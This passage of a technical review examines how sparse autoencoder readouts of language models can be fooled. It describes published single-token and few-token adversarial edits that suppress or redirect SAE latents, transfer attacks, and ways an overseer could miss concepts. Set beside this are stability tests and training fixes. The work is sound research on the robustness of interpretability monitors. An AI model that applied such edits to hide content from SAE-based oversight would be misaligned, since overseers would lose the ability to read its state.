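| Model and layer | Overlap of unrelated pair before attack | Overlap with target after targeted attack | Overlap with original after untargeted attack |
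| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 10 | 41.7% | 57.9% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 20 | 32.4% | 56.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 30 | 21.4% | 51.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 10 | 47.2% | 64.8% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 36.1% | 57.9% | 17.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 30 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 40 | 15.7% | 39.1% | 6.3% |

Untargeted attacks do more damage in deeper layers. Targeted attacks reach a lower final overlap in deeper layers, which Li and colleagues describe as a slight decrease in effectiveness, but they also start from a lower overlap. On Llama 3 8B, the targeted attack adds 16 percentage points of overlap at layer 10 and 30 points at layer 30. Li and colleagues think deeper layers hold more abstract and distributed representations, which makes it harder to steer the model towards one fixed set of latents. They attribute the trend to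 the language model, not the SAEs. For the conference version, they repeated the depth test on AdvBench with a single token throughout and found the same trends.

At every layer in the table, the edited sentence shares fewer top latents with its original than two unrelated sentences share with each other. Unrelated sentences have little in common except the added instruction, so if the edit only erased the sentence's content, the overlap should fall no further than the level of an unrelated pair. It falls well below that, so the new token must also displace latents that unrelated sentences share. An overlap of 10.9% therefore doesn't mean that the readout has lost 89% of its information about the topic.

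An attacker might not know which model will read the text, so Li and colleagues also tested texts edited to fool one model on the other. After untargeted edits made for Llama 3 8B, the overlap with the original text in Gemma 2 9B was about 55%; in the opposite direction, it was 56% to 59%. Targeted edits kept roughly half to two thirds of their effect. Adding three tokens raised the overlap with the target by 46% to 49% of its starting value, and replacing one token raised it by 16% to 19%. The conference version also reports that transferred attacks are clearly weaker but keep some effect. Edits that work on several models would help an attacker who lacks access to the target model's weights, but these experiments transferred only attacks on the whole set of latents. An attack on a single latent has no counterpart in the other model because the two models' latents don't correspond.

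### What the edits do to the sentence

All of the examples below come from the news and film-review data that Li and colleagues used.

| Original text | Replaced token | Goal | Overlap before | Overlap after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federated sales decline in August | "sales" becomes "defenses" | Towards "Legendary double for El Guerrouj" | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| a subtle and well-crafted (for the most part) chiller | The opening bracket becomes "atividade" | Towards "and the lesson, in the end, is nothing new" | 29.2% | 67.3% |
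| Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views | "Depot" becomes "UITableView" | Away from the original | 100% | 23.8% |
| blanchett 's performance confirms her power once again | "again" becomes "adaptiveStyles" | Away from the original | 100% | 18.3% |

The second row is close to a pure false change, in which the readout changes but the meaning does not. The Portuguese word for "activity" replaces a bracket, and the critic's opinion of the film is as clear as before. The fourth row is similar, since "once again" adds little to the praise for Blanchett.

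The first row is different because the edited headline, "Federated defenses decline in August", no longer reports on a retailer's sales. A readout that kept every latent for retail would therefore be wrong. The target is a sports headline about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj, and "defenses" is common in sports reporting, so some of the extra overlap may come from latents that respond correctly to the new word. The published example gives only the overlap ratio, not the labels of the latents that changed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

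In the third row, the edit replaces half of a company's name with "UITableView", a component of Apple's toolkit for building apps. A reader can still tell that somebody's profits disappointed, but "Office UITableView" is not a company, so a readout that loses its latents for office supplies or shops is losing concepts the text no longer supports. Three of the four untargeted population-level examples in the conference version insert a programming term like this one.

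The examples for single latents raise the same difficulty. Changing "to" to "mycelium" in "Colgate to cut workforce" moves one latent from rank 4 to rank 1,247. Changing the last word of "Update 1: Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent" to "Explanation" moves another from rank 8 to rank 3,006. A reader could probably still recover the original meaning of either headline. But Li and colleagues identify these latents only by number, and if the second one represents percentages, removing "Percent" should have switched it off.

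Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a small experiment by starting from the label. They picked latents with clear descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, and found the sentences that activated them most strongly. They then tried to switch each latent off at the word where it had been active, without adding the summarising instruction. One of these latents responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". Its top sentence describes a man who, after being stabbed, grabs a radio and hurls it against a post. Changing "several times" to "Mesozoic times" switches the latent off at the word "hurled".

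The sentence still contains "hurled", and the word still refers to the same act. This is the clearest published example of a failure judged by meaning, because the label still applies after the edit but the latent no longer activates. It also shows that an overseer can miss a concept even when checking every word and not only the end of the text. However, Li and colleagues illustrate the method with just two latents and give no success rate, so the example shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

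### Can a probe still find the topic?

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the language model's activations to test whether the edits disturb the model itself. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. Each probe was trained to detect the concept that defines its dataset: whether a request is harmful, whether a headline is about business, whether a review is positive, or whether a sentence is about art or the humanities. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts.

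They then tested each probe on 600 edited texts. The figures are the increases, in percentage points, in how often the probe missed the concept compared with the original texts.

| Model | AdvBench | AG News | SST2 | Art & Science |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The largest increase, 4.5 points, is 27 extra misses among 600 texts. In all three models the highest figure is for film reviews. This makes sense because a single word often conveys a critic's verdict, while a business headline has several words that mark it as business. In the AdvBench results, which matter most for oversight, a probe that flags harmful requests still flagged nearly all of them after edits that thoroughly changed the SAE's readout.

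Li and colleagues infer that the attacks "do not substantially alter the base model's internal representations". The probes can't support a claim that broad. A probe's score for a hidden state h is

s = w · h + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If an edit changes the hidden state to h′, the score changes by

s′ − s = w · (h′ − h)

This difference is zero whenever the hidden state moves at right angles to w, however far it moves. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and the probe measures movement along only one direction. The miss rate counts only yes and no answers, so even a move along w doesn't affect it unless the score crosses the threshold. The probes do show that the edits preserved one broad distinction.

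That distinction can survive a serious change in meaning. "Federated defenses decline in August" might well still count as business because of "Federated" and "decline", so a probe could classify the text correctly even though its main fact is gone. The readout is much finer, covering dozens of latents that may represent anything from retail to the month of August. The SAE looks fragile in this comparison partly because the probe has a far easier task.

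It would be fairer to train a second probe on the SAE's latents and test it with the same yes-or-no question on the same edited texts. If that probe also kept finding the business headlines, the readout would have kept its broad meaning despite the change in its top latents. If it failed while the probe on hidden states succeeded, the loss would have to come from the SAE. Mei and Ma (2026) used this kind of probe in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained linear safety classifiers on the latents of two SAEs using unedited prompts, froze them, and measured how the classifiers' decisions changed when the prompts were edited.

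Two further features of the test favour the probes. First, the search optimised its edits against the SAE, not the probes, so the SAE faced a worst-case test and the probes faced something closer to an average case. Second, the published scores cover only texts that contain the concept. A probe that labelled almost any input "business" would score just as well. The miss rates alone cannot rule this out, but accuracy on edited sports headlines would have shown whether it was happening.

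### Does the model still summarise the text correctly?

The model's continuation of the instruction at the end of each text provides another check. If the continuation after "The previous sentence is about" names the same topic before and after the edit, the model has evidently kept track of it. Li and colleagues reviewed such continuations by hand and found that the new token rarely appeared in them. They present this as a qualitative check and give no count.

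In the first version, Li and colleagues sampled 100 successful attacks for each type of edit, had the model produce five continuations for each attack, and asked another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the topic had changed. By majority vote, the topic stayed the same in 93% to 100% of cases. The lowest figures on Art & Science, 93% and 94%, came from attacks that added three tokens. They also labelled 100 pairs of continuations themselves and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 98.

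This check is also coarse. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether two summaries had the same main topic, and the sample "no" answer contrasted Greek tragedy with blockchain. It accepted a pair for a sentence about a painter of dreamscapes. Before the edit, Llama 3 8B continued with the artist and her painting of a dream. After the edit, it continued with the artist's life and a birth in 1989. Both are about an artist, but only the first mentions the dream.

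The high scores are also somewhat circular. Li and colleagues used this same check to decide how many tokens an attack could add, limiting the edits to lengths at which the summaries mostly survived. The scores therefore show that the limit was sensible, but are less useful as independent evidence that SAEs break before models do.

In one of the failures, the attack added "differential geometry" and "Degrees" to the end of a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist. Gemma 2 9B then described the sentence as being about the differential geometry of curves and surfaces. If the SAE's readout indicated geometry, it matched the output the model was about to produce. Counting this as an SAE failure would then be a mistake, at least if the readout is supposed to describe the model's state.

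The hidden state at "about", where the SAE was read, may have changed even if the summary did not. Most of the published continuations begin with "the", and the words that matter come later. The model generates each of them from a new position, where it can use the original sentence again. The hidden state at "about" could therefore be badly disturbed and the summary still be correct, as long as the disturbance did not reach those later positions.

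### What a synonym does

If the adversarial edits are special, a harmless edit of the same size should have much less effect. Li and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4.1-mini for 50 versions of a text, each with one token replaced by a synonym, and averaging the results. They call this a constrained synonym attack, but it works as a control because it involves no search.

| Model and dictionary size | Overlap with the original | Chosen latents that changed status |
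| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-2B, 16,000 latents | 73.4% | 0% |
| Gemma2-2B, 65,000 latents | 70.9% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B, 16,000 latents | 71.5% | 0% |
| Gemma2-9B, 131,000 latents | 68.7% | 0% |
| Llama3-8B, 131,000 latents | 66.2% | 0% |

Replacing one token with a synonym removes about 30% of the readout's top latents. This is probably the paper's most troubling result for anyone who reads SAE output as a list of facts about a text, because nobody was trying to cause the loss. Both Gemma models lost slightly more with the larger dictionary, but a difference of less than three percentage points in two models is weak evidence.

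An untargeted attack lowers the overlap from 100% to between 20% and 30%, a fall of 70 to 80 percentage points, but swapping a word for a synonym already lowers it by roughly 30 points. The remaining 40 to 50 points need an explanation that involves the attack, such as the precision of the search, the strangeness of the tokens it finds, or real changes in meaning. For the targeted attacks, Li and colleagues report that the best overlap between an edited text and an unrelated target is only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap between a text and its synonym-swapped version.

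No synonym changed the status of any chosen latent, whereas adversarial search switched off 23% to 34% of the highest-valued latents in the first version of the paper. Taken at face value, the synonym result is reassuring for people who rely on a few strong latents and ignore the rest of the readout. It also implies that the population-level losses fall mostly on weaker latents.

But the synonym control used the untargeted rule for choosing latents, which picks those with the highest and lowest values. The lowest are probably dead, and no edit had activated them. Some of the highest probably respond to the fixed instruction. A result of zero was therefore close to certain in advance for both groups. An overseer would care about the latents that are active on the given text and inactive on others. The targeted attacks choose latents this way, but Li and colleagues did not run the synonym control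 on them.

They also report no check that the synonyms preserved the meaning. The risk is smaller than with the synonym attacks that Morris and colleagues examined, because nobody chose these synonyms for their effect on the readout. But a synonym can still change the sense or register of a five-token headline, and such changes may account for a small part of the 30%.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

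A synonym differs from an adversarial token in at least two ways: it fits the sentence, and it wasn't chosen by a search. An evaluator could test which difference matters by putting a random token at each position and measuring the overlap again. If random tokens left the overlap near 70%, the further fall with adversarial tokens would be due to the search. If random tokens brought it down to 30%, most of the fall would come from putting a word that doesn't belong into a short text.

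The transfer results give a rough idea of the effect of an arbitrary strange token, because a token optimised for one model is fairly arbitrary to another. In the first version, replacing a token with one chosen for Llama 3 8B left Gemma 2 9B with an overlap of 55.7%, while one chosen for Gemma 2 9B itself left 20.2%. In the later version, a synonym left the same model with 68.7%. The comparison is imprecise because the texts differ between versions and attacks partly carry over between models, but it suggests that the token's strangeness causes some of the drop in overlap and the search causes more of it.

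Random replacement would also give the targeted attacks a proper baseline. Selecting pairs for low overlap includes some whose overlap is low by chance, and almost any edit would tend to bring those back towards the average. Unselected pairs in the first version averaged 31% to 33%, so this effect could explain a few points but not a rise to 61%. A single random draw would be too noisy. Mei and Ma handle this well in their study of unoptimised prompt changes by making each type of change in five ways, drawing three random versions of each, and checking on held-out versions whether the same latents respond in the same direction.

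Li and colleagues also don't report how far the edit moves the hidden state. An SAE's encoder is a fixed function of the hidden state, so if the readout changes, the hidden state must have changed too. If a tiny movement replaced 75% of the top latents, that would point to a fragile SAE, whereas a movement as large as the distance between two unrelated texts would mean that the SAE was accurately reflecting a large disruption in the model's state. Li and colleagues compute the cosine similarity of the pre-activations to guide their search, but they don't report that either. Using pairs of single words, Bolik and colleagues found that the overlap of active latents tends to follow the similarity of the hidden states, though not perfectly. This gives some reason to expect that the hidden state shifted substantially in the cases where Li and colleagues saw the largest changes.

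Such a measurement needs a baseline. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a comparable measurement with a baseline for models that reason in vectors instead of written steps. For a text model called CODI, attacks on maths questions reduced the cosine similarity between the original and attacked vectors to 0.63, compared with 0.28 between the vectors for two different questions. The attack changed the model's state substantially, but less than a different question would. For SkiLa, a model that also handles images, the similarity was 0.978 after an attack and 0.980 between different questions. SkiLa's vectors barely change with the question, so their high similarity after an attack doesn't show that the model is robust. A hidden state taken after the same five-word instruction every time could have a high similarity for the same reason.

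Neither control would establish what the edited text means. People would have to read the edited texts and judge whether each label that disappeared still applied. An easier step would be to confine the search to synonyms, which would limit the attack to edits that mostly keep the meaning. Li and colleagues already had 50 synonym versions of each text and the overlap for each version. Reporting the lowest of the 50 overlaps next to the average would have given a first estimate of how much an attacker can change the readout without changing the text's meaning.

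## How stable are the active latents under ordinary rewording?

In Li and colleagues' control, replacing one word with a synonym that was not chosen to do damage removed about 30% of the readout's top latents. The measured effect of an attack is hard to judge without this kind of baseline. Other researchers have measured ordinary instability more thoroughly, using new examples, added adjectives and whole paraphrases. All three kinds of test found latents that switch off without an attack, and in the paraphrase tests, latents that had been barely active were by far the most likely to switch off.

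### New texts that resemble a latent's examples

A latent's top examples show where it is active, but not where it should have been active and wasn't. A latent for harmful requests could have only harmful requests as its top examples and still stay off for most others. To measure these misses, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses feature sensitivity, the probability that a latent (a "feature" in the paper) activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

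For each latent, the test used 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens of text. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a sample weighted by activation strength. Each snippet included ten tokens on either side of the activating token. GPT-4.1-mini received the snippets with the activating tokens marked and wrote ten new texts with the properties the snippets shared. The latent's score is the share of those new texts that activate it. For example, one latent is active on the word "resource" in programming. One of its original snippets is a question about the Java equivalent of JavaScript's resource folder, and one of the generated texts is a question about how to configure the resource directory in a Python application.

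The method doesn't use labels, so a bad label can't lower the score. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

A low score could still mean that GPT-4.1-mini had missed the pattern. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators, at least one of whom was an author, a latent's examples next to one further text without revealing where that text came from. The annotators judged 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their latent and rated 79% indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Most of the failures therefore look like real misses by the latent. Because people checked the texts, this test comes closer to a meaning criterion than a limit on token edits does. But it covers only misses, so a latent that was active on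 every text would get a perfect score.

The most detailed results come from an SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 latents tested scored well on sensitivity, which was only weakly correlated with the automatic interpretability score (0.24). Among the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half of the generated texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, which is fair as a count, although the 82 are only 6% of the group. Eight interpretable latents never activated, perhaps, for three of them, because the generated texts opened with the target word and gave it no context.

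These figures describe an unusually robust selection of latents. The analysis included a latent only if it was active on at least 90% of its own shortened snippets, which excluded 51% of latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in those with a million. Tian and colleagues set this rule to avoid mistaking the effect of shortening the text for low sensitivity. But shortening a text to 21 tokens is itself a mild edit, and most latents in the widest SAEs did not reliably stay active after it.

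Even among the remaining latents, sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. Across 29 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, average scores fell from 0.92–0.94 at the smallest width to 0.85–0.87 at a million latents. The same trend appeared in seven types of SAE on two models, including Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the hidden state by itself so that general concepts keep their own latents. The decline across whole dictionaries may be steeper than these averages suggest, because the 90% rule removed more latents from the wider SAEs.

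### Adding an adjective to a noun

Bolik and colleagues argue that if latents stand for separate concepts, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should add latents to the readout and keep those for "shovel". They built 200 chains of phrases, each starting with a bare noun and adding up to five compatible adjectives in front of it. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the latents only at the noun, where the hidden state also reflects the adjectives before it.

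The lost-latent rate is the share of the bare noun's latents that are no longer active:

R = |S(t_0) \ S(t_k)| / |S(t_0)|

S(t_0) is the set of latents active on the bare noun, and S(t_k) is the set active on the same noun after k adjectives. The backslash selects latents that are in the first set but not the second, so newly active latents don't count. If "shovel" activates 80 latents and 24 of them are off in "yellow shovel", the rate is 30%.

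Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents across eight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The share rose with depth, and in the deeper layers a single adjective switched off around half. Going from one adjective to five added roughly another 20 percentage points, but the first adjective usually had the largest effect. SAEs can do much better under ideal conditions. When Bolik and colleagues built artificial hidden states by adding two known directions together, sufficiently wide SAEs kept nearly all the expected latents.

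Some of the losses in real models may be correct. In "This is a shovel", the noun comes directly after "a", and a latent for that grammatical pattern ought to switch off once "yellow" comes between them. Latents of this kind would also help explain why the first adjective causes the largest loss. Bolik and colleagues found that automatic labels scored slightly lower for the lost latents than for the surviving ones, but they did not check whether each lost latent's label still applied to the longer phrase. Although the test is motivated by meaning, it therefore measures only whether latents stay active.

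Bolik and colleagues point out that a TopK SAE cannot meet the standard, because new latents displace old ones. If k is 50 and "shovel" activates 50 latents, the loss rate can be zero only if the adjective adds no new latents. If "yellow" requires ten new latents, the rate is at least 20% even when every active latent is correct. This limit is looser when a noun spans several tokens, because the test pools their latents, or when a TopK SAE has fewer than k positive pre-activations. The fixed number of latents can't fully explain the losses, because JumpReLU SAEs, which can add latents freely, lost similar shares.

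### Where the lost latents go

A latent missing at one layer may have been active at an earlier one. To check this, Bolik and colleagues applied the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred to the same phrase's hidden states at earlier layers. In Gemma 3 270M, the share of lost latents that had been active earlier peaked at roughly 60% in the middle layers. Most of these latents had been active on the noun itself.

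The model may therefore have represented the concept at an earlier layer and be computing something else by the layer being examined. An overseer who reads several layers would recover some of what they would miss by reading only one. However, an SAE trained on one layer's hidden states may misread another's, so an activation at an earlier layer is only suggestive evidence that the model was using the concept.

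In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier had pre-activations near zero on the noun (no further from zero in either direction than the latent's own JumpReLU threshold). Few were clearly negative. The hidden state contained less evidence for these latents than before, but little strong evidence against them.

Other models gave different results. In Mistral 7B, nearly all of these latents were clearly negative, and in GPT-2 many fell into neither category. The SAEs' sparsity rules may partly explain the difference. Mistral's SAE uses ReLU, so an inactive latent can't have a positive pre-activation, and Bolik and colleagues counted only values within 0.1 of zero as near zero. GPT-2's SAE uses TopK, so a latent pushed out of the top k can have a pre-activation well above 0.1, which puts it in neither category.

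Two familiar explanations only partly account for the losses. The first is that latent directions are not exactly at right angles, so adding some can push others below their thresholds. When Bolik and colleagues added random latent directions to hidden states, they got losses of a similar size at some layers, but these losses did not rise with depth as they had with real phrases. The second is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. Absorption should be milder in Matryoshka SAEs, but they showed the same broad trends as the other SAEs.

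### Do shared latents track human categories?

If overlapping latents meant overlapping concepts, words from the same human category should share more latents. Bolik and colleagues tested this with data from classic psychology studies, which list members of categories such as "bird" and people's ratings of how typical each member is. They grouped the words by their shared latents, then compared the groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

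At its best layer, the main SAE for Gemma 3 270M scored 0.42, while grouping by the cosine similarity of the hidden states scored 0.47. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAEs scored clearly lower than the hidden states (0.30 against 0.43). On Gemma 3 27B, the best SAE scored slightly higher (0.44 against 0.40). Within categories, shared latents had almost no correlation with the typicality ratings, and the hidden states' correlation was not much stronger.

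Shared latents track the model's hidden states more closely than human categories. A fall in the concept overlap ratio is therefore better evidence that the model's hidden states have changed than that a person would see different concepts in the text.

### Paraphrases and the cutoff

Whole paraphrases are a broader test than single adjectives. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reword texts and checked by hand that the meaning had not changed. They redefined sensitivity as the probability that a latent active on the original text is also active on its paraphrase. Their main experiments used TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and they averaged each text's hidden states before passing them to the SAE.

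They called a latent rare if it was active on 0.5% to 5% of hidden states, and common if it was active on at least half. Moving from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 latents with k = 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.650 to 0.585, and that of common latents only from 0.998 to 0.956. The analysis leaves out latents active on less than 0.5% of hidden states, which make up about three quarters of those ever active in the larger SAE. These presumably represent many of the most specific concepts, so the result provides little evidence about a latent for, say, one particular chemical weapon.

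Larger dictionaries usually come with a larger k, so Huang and colleagues separated the two effects by training SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents for each width and each value of k.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number selected (k = 32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

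Width made almost no difference, while raising k reduced sensitivity by nearly 15 points. The paper attributes this drop to latents crowding near the selection cutoff. The last selected latent led the first rejected one by less than 0.01 on about 10% of texts with k = 32, and on 54% with k = 128. When the gap is this small, a slight change in the hidden state can reverse their order.

A latent's margin, its distance from the cutoff, predicts well whether it will stay active when the text is paraphrased. Huang and colleagues sorted latents into eight equal groups by their margin on the original text. A paraphrase deactivated 94.1% of the latents in the group nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those in the farthest group. The pattern also appears beyond TopK SAEs, in a public JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 9B, where the latents closest to their thresholds dropped out 61.8% of the time and the most distant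 1.5%.

These results appear to contradict Tian and colleagues, who found that width lowers sensitivity and that SAEs with more active latents have higher sensitivity. The choice of texts may explain the disagreement over the number of active latents. Tian and colleagues wrote new texts modelled mostly on a latent's strongest examples, where the latent is usually far above the cutoff. A larger budget of active latents lowers the cutoff and makes such a latent more likely to stay on. Huang and colleagues counted every case in which a rare latent was active, however weakly, and a larger budget adds many weak cases that a smaller one would have excluded. The disagreement over width is harder to resolve because the two studies tested very different widths. The widest SAE in the factorial experiment had 12,288 latents, fewer than the narrowest Gemma Scope SAE for which Tian and colleagues published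 averages.

The paraphrase results also provide a baseline for attacks. A size-weighted average of the JumpReLU groups implies that an ordinary paraphrase switched off about 24% of the active latents. The same calculation for the main TopK SAE gives about half, although that count seems to include latents that TopK selected but whose values were not positive. Li and colleagues' one-token attacks removed 70% to 80% of the top latents from a different JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 9B. The comparison is rough because they read the latents at a single position, whereas the paraphrase study averaged over each text. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that an edit found by search removes a much larger share of latents than rewording does. Even without an attacker, an overseer who treats each missing latent as a sign of a missing concept would often be wrong.

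### Training for stability

If paraphrases push latents across the cutoff, training can try to keep them above it. Huang and colleagues add a penalty to the usual reconstruction objective, which they call pairwise rank stabilization. For a text x and its paraphrase x′, the penalty is

L_rank = λ · average over latents i active on x of max(0, γ − (a_i(x′) − B(x′)))

Here a_i(x′) is the latent's pre-activation on the paraphrase, and B(x′) is a smoothed average of the pre-activations just below the cutoff, weighted toward the highest. The penalty is zero if a_i(x′) exceeds B(x′) by at least γ, and it grows as the margin shrinks below γ. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight relative to reconstruction.

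They compared this penalty with several others on the SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

| Added training objective | Rare-latent sensitivity | Reconstruction error | Latents ever active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.585 | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Make the active sets of text and paraphrase agree | 0.655 | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment of text and paraphrase | 0.505 | 0.881 | 96.8% |
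| Widen the gap at the cutoff on every text | 0.428 | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Widen the gap for rare latents only | 0.562 | 0.819 | 97.3% |
| Rank stabilization | 0.707 | 0.888 | 96.7% |

Widening the gap everywhere made the cutoff less crowded, but it quadrupled the reconstruction error, left a quarter of the dictionary unused, and made rare latents less stable. Rank stabilization worked by changing which latents stayed above the cutoff, without reducing the crowding. It barely increased reconstruction error, but it requires paraphrases for training.

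Huang and colleagues had chosen the settings for rank stabilization using the same texts as in their first test, so they repeated the test on 1,712 pairs they had not used for that choice. Sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.8 points, compared with 12.3 in the first test.

A secondary measure casts doubt on what the gain means, because most of the improvement on it came from latents becoming more readily active on any text. The share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755, but the share active on a paraphrase of a different text also rose, from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap widened by only one point, from 0.238 to 0.248. Huang and colleagues report that false positives on unrelated text stayed low in a separate audit. Even so, the untreated SAE's 0.452 is surprisingly high, since a latent that is active on at most 5% of hidden states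 should not be active on nearly half of unrelated paraphrases. Averaging the hidden states may be responsible, because the SAE learned its dictionary from the states of single tokens.

The repair also hasn't carried over convincingly to other models. It raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.929 to 0.946 on Qwen2.5-1.5B but lowered it slightly on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.647 to 0.639. Huang and colleagues connect the Gemma result to that model's less crowded cutoff, which leaves the penalty less to fix. But Gemma's rare latents were still far from stable, so something other than crowding must be removing many of them.

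Choosing a smaller k is a simpler remedy. Reducing k from 128 to 32 raised rare-latent sensitivity by nearly 15 points on average, more than rank stabilization did, but at the largest width it increased the reconstruction error from 0.89 to 1.35. An operator with an existing SAE could show each latent's margin next to its label and put little weight on latents near the cutoff. This requires no retraining and, judging by the paraphrase data, would probably work well for ordinary text. Nobody has shown that it would work against someone searching for edits that shrink a particular latent's margin.

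### SAE codes as a measure of preserved meaning

All of these tests hold the meaning fixed and check whether the latents change. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) instead use the latents to decide whether the meaning has stayed the same. They study attacks that try to tell from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. Such an attack might serve as evidence in a copyright case, unless the developer had paraphrased the texts before training on them.

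To create these paraphrases, they have a language model write three versions of each prose passage. They keep the version with the best balance between preserved meaning and few shared words. Their measure of meaning, the Semantic Persistence Score, is the average cosine similarity between SAE outputs for the K original passages and their rewritten versions:

SPS(x, x̃) = (1/K) · Σ f(s_k) · f(s̃_k) / (‖f(s_k)‖ ‖f(s̃_k)‖)

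Here f(s_k) is the vector of latent values for the k-th passage, and f(s̃_k) is the vector for its paraphrase. The values come from an SAE on Gemma 2B, which is separate from the model under investigation.

Cosine similarity is a sensible choice because it depends mostly on strong latents, which tend to stay active after rewording. Losing many weak latents would lower it much less than it would lower the overlap ratio. Even so, unstable latents could produce a low score when the meaning hasn't changed. A paraphrase that reverses one important fact could also score high, because it could leave nearly all the strong latents in place.

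Ertan and colleagues also use the score twice, to select paraphrases and then to show that the selected paraphrases kept their meaning. Any errors the SAE makes during selection will therefore make the paraphrases look more faithful than they are. They do have some independent support. The score consistently separated ordinary paraphrases from versions without names, numbers and dates, although its absolute level varied between models. On average, language-model judges also rated answers from models trained on the paraphrases at least as highly as answers from models trained on the originals (52.8 against 49.5). The paraphrases evidently kept much of the useful content, so the copyright argument doesn't depend on the score alone.

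They decided against human evaluation because it is expensive and does not scale. A small set of phrases with known meanings would still be a useful check. If the score ranked "flights from Florida to New York" closer to "flights from New York to Florida" than to a true paraphrase, it would be measuring shared subject matter more than preserved meaning.

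## Can a latent fire without the concept it is named after?

A latent can stay active when a text is reworded and still have the wrong label. Suppose a latent labelled "careful reasoning" actually responds to the word "therefore". It will stay active on any paraphrase that keeps the word, so a stability test using those paraphrases would not reveal the mistake. To find it, an evaluator has to look for texts that contradict the label. These are either false positives, which activate the latent without containing the concept, or false negatives, which contain the concept without activating the latent. Identifying either kind requires a criterion for whether a text contains the concept.

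To find "reasoning" latents, researchers often pick those that are more active on chains of thought, where a model writes out its intermediate steps, than on ordinary text. But chains of thought also differ in wording. They are full of phrases such as "wait" and "first, I need to", and a latent that detects one of those phrases would pass the comparison. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents chosen this way respond to reasoning or only to its wording.

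### Criteria and candidates

Ma and colleagues count a latent as genuine only if it meets all three of these criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | The latent is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text | Compare reasoning texts with web texts |
| No spurious correlation | The latent stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore" | Insert such phrases into web texts, or write new texts around them |
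| Invariance under paraphrase | The latent stays active when the wording changes but the logic does not | Paraphrase the reasoning texts that activate it most |

The specificity test supplied the candidates. Ma and colleagues ran 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 web texts through each model and recorded each latent's highest activation anywhere in each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

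d = (average on reasoning texts − average on web texts) / pooled standard deviation

If a latent averages 12 on reasoning texts and 8 on web texts, and the standard deviation is 5, d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the highest d as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which covered six open models, several layers, three ranking methods and two reasoning datasets. One dataset contains maths solutions and the other contains step-by-step answers to general questions.

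Most of the candidate latents were weak detectors of reasoning even before adversarial testing. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues ranked latents by how often they were more active on a random reasoning text than on a random web text. The top 100 averaged 67%, against 50% for chance. The texts had at most 64 tokens, or two or three sentences, which leaves little room for a long deduction.

The two reasoning datasets also produced different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for the maths solutions were also in the top 100 for the general questions. A latent for general reasoning should rank highly on both lists. The small overlap could mean that each kind of reasoning has its own latents, or that the latents respond to the vocabulary of each dataset.

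### Injecting a few tokens

For each candidate latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then added a few of these tokens to 500 web texts and measured the change in the latent's activation, again with Cohen's d. They tried eight ways of adding the tokens. Some put three tokens at the start of the text, scattered them through it or replaced existing words with them, while others inserted two-word or three-word sequences. They classified each latent by the method that had the largest effect.

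The 14 main configurations have 1,400 candidates between them, counting a latent again each time it appears in another configuration. Adding up the published counts gives these totals:

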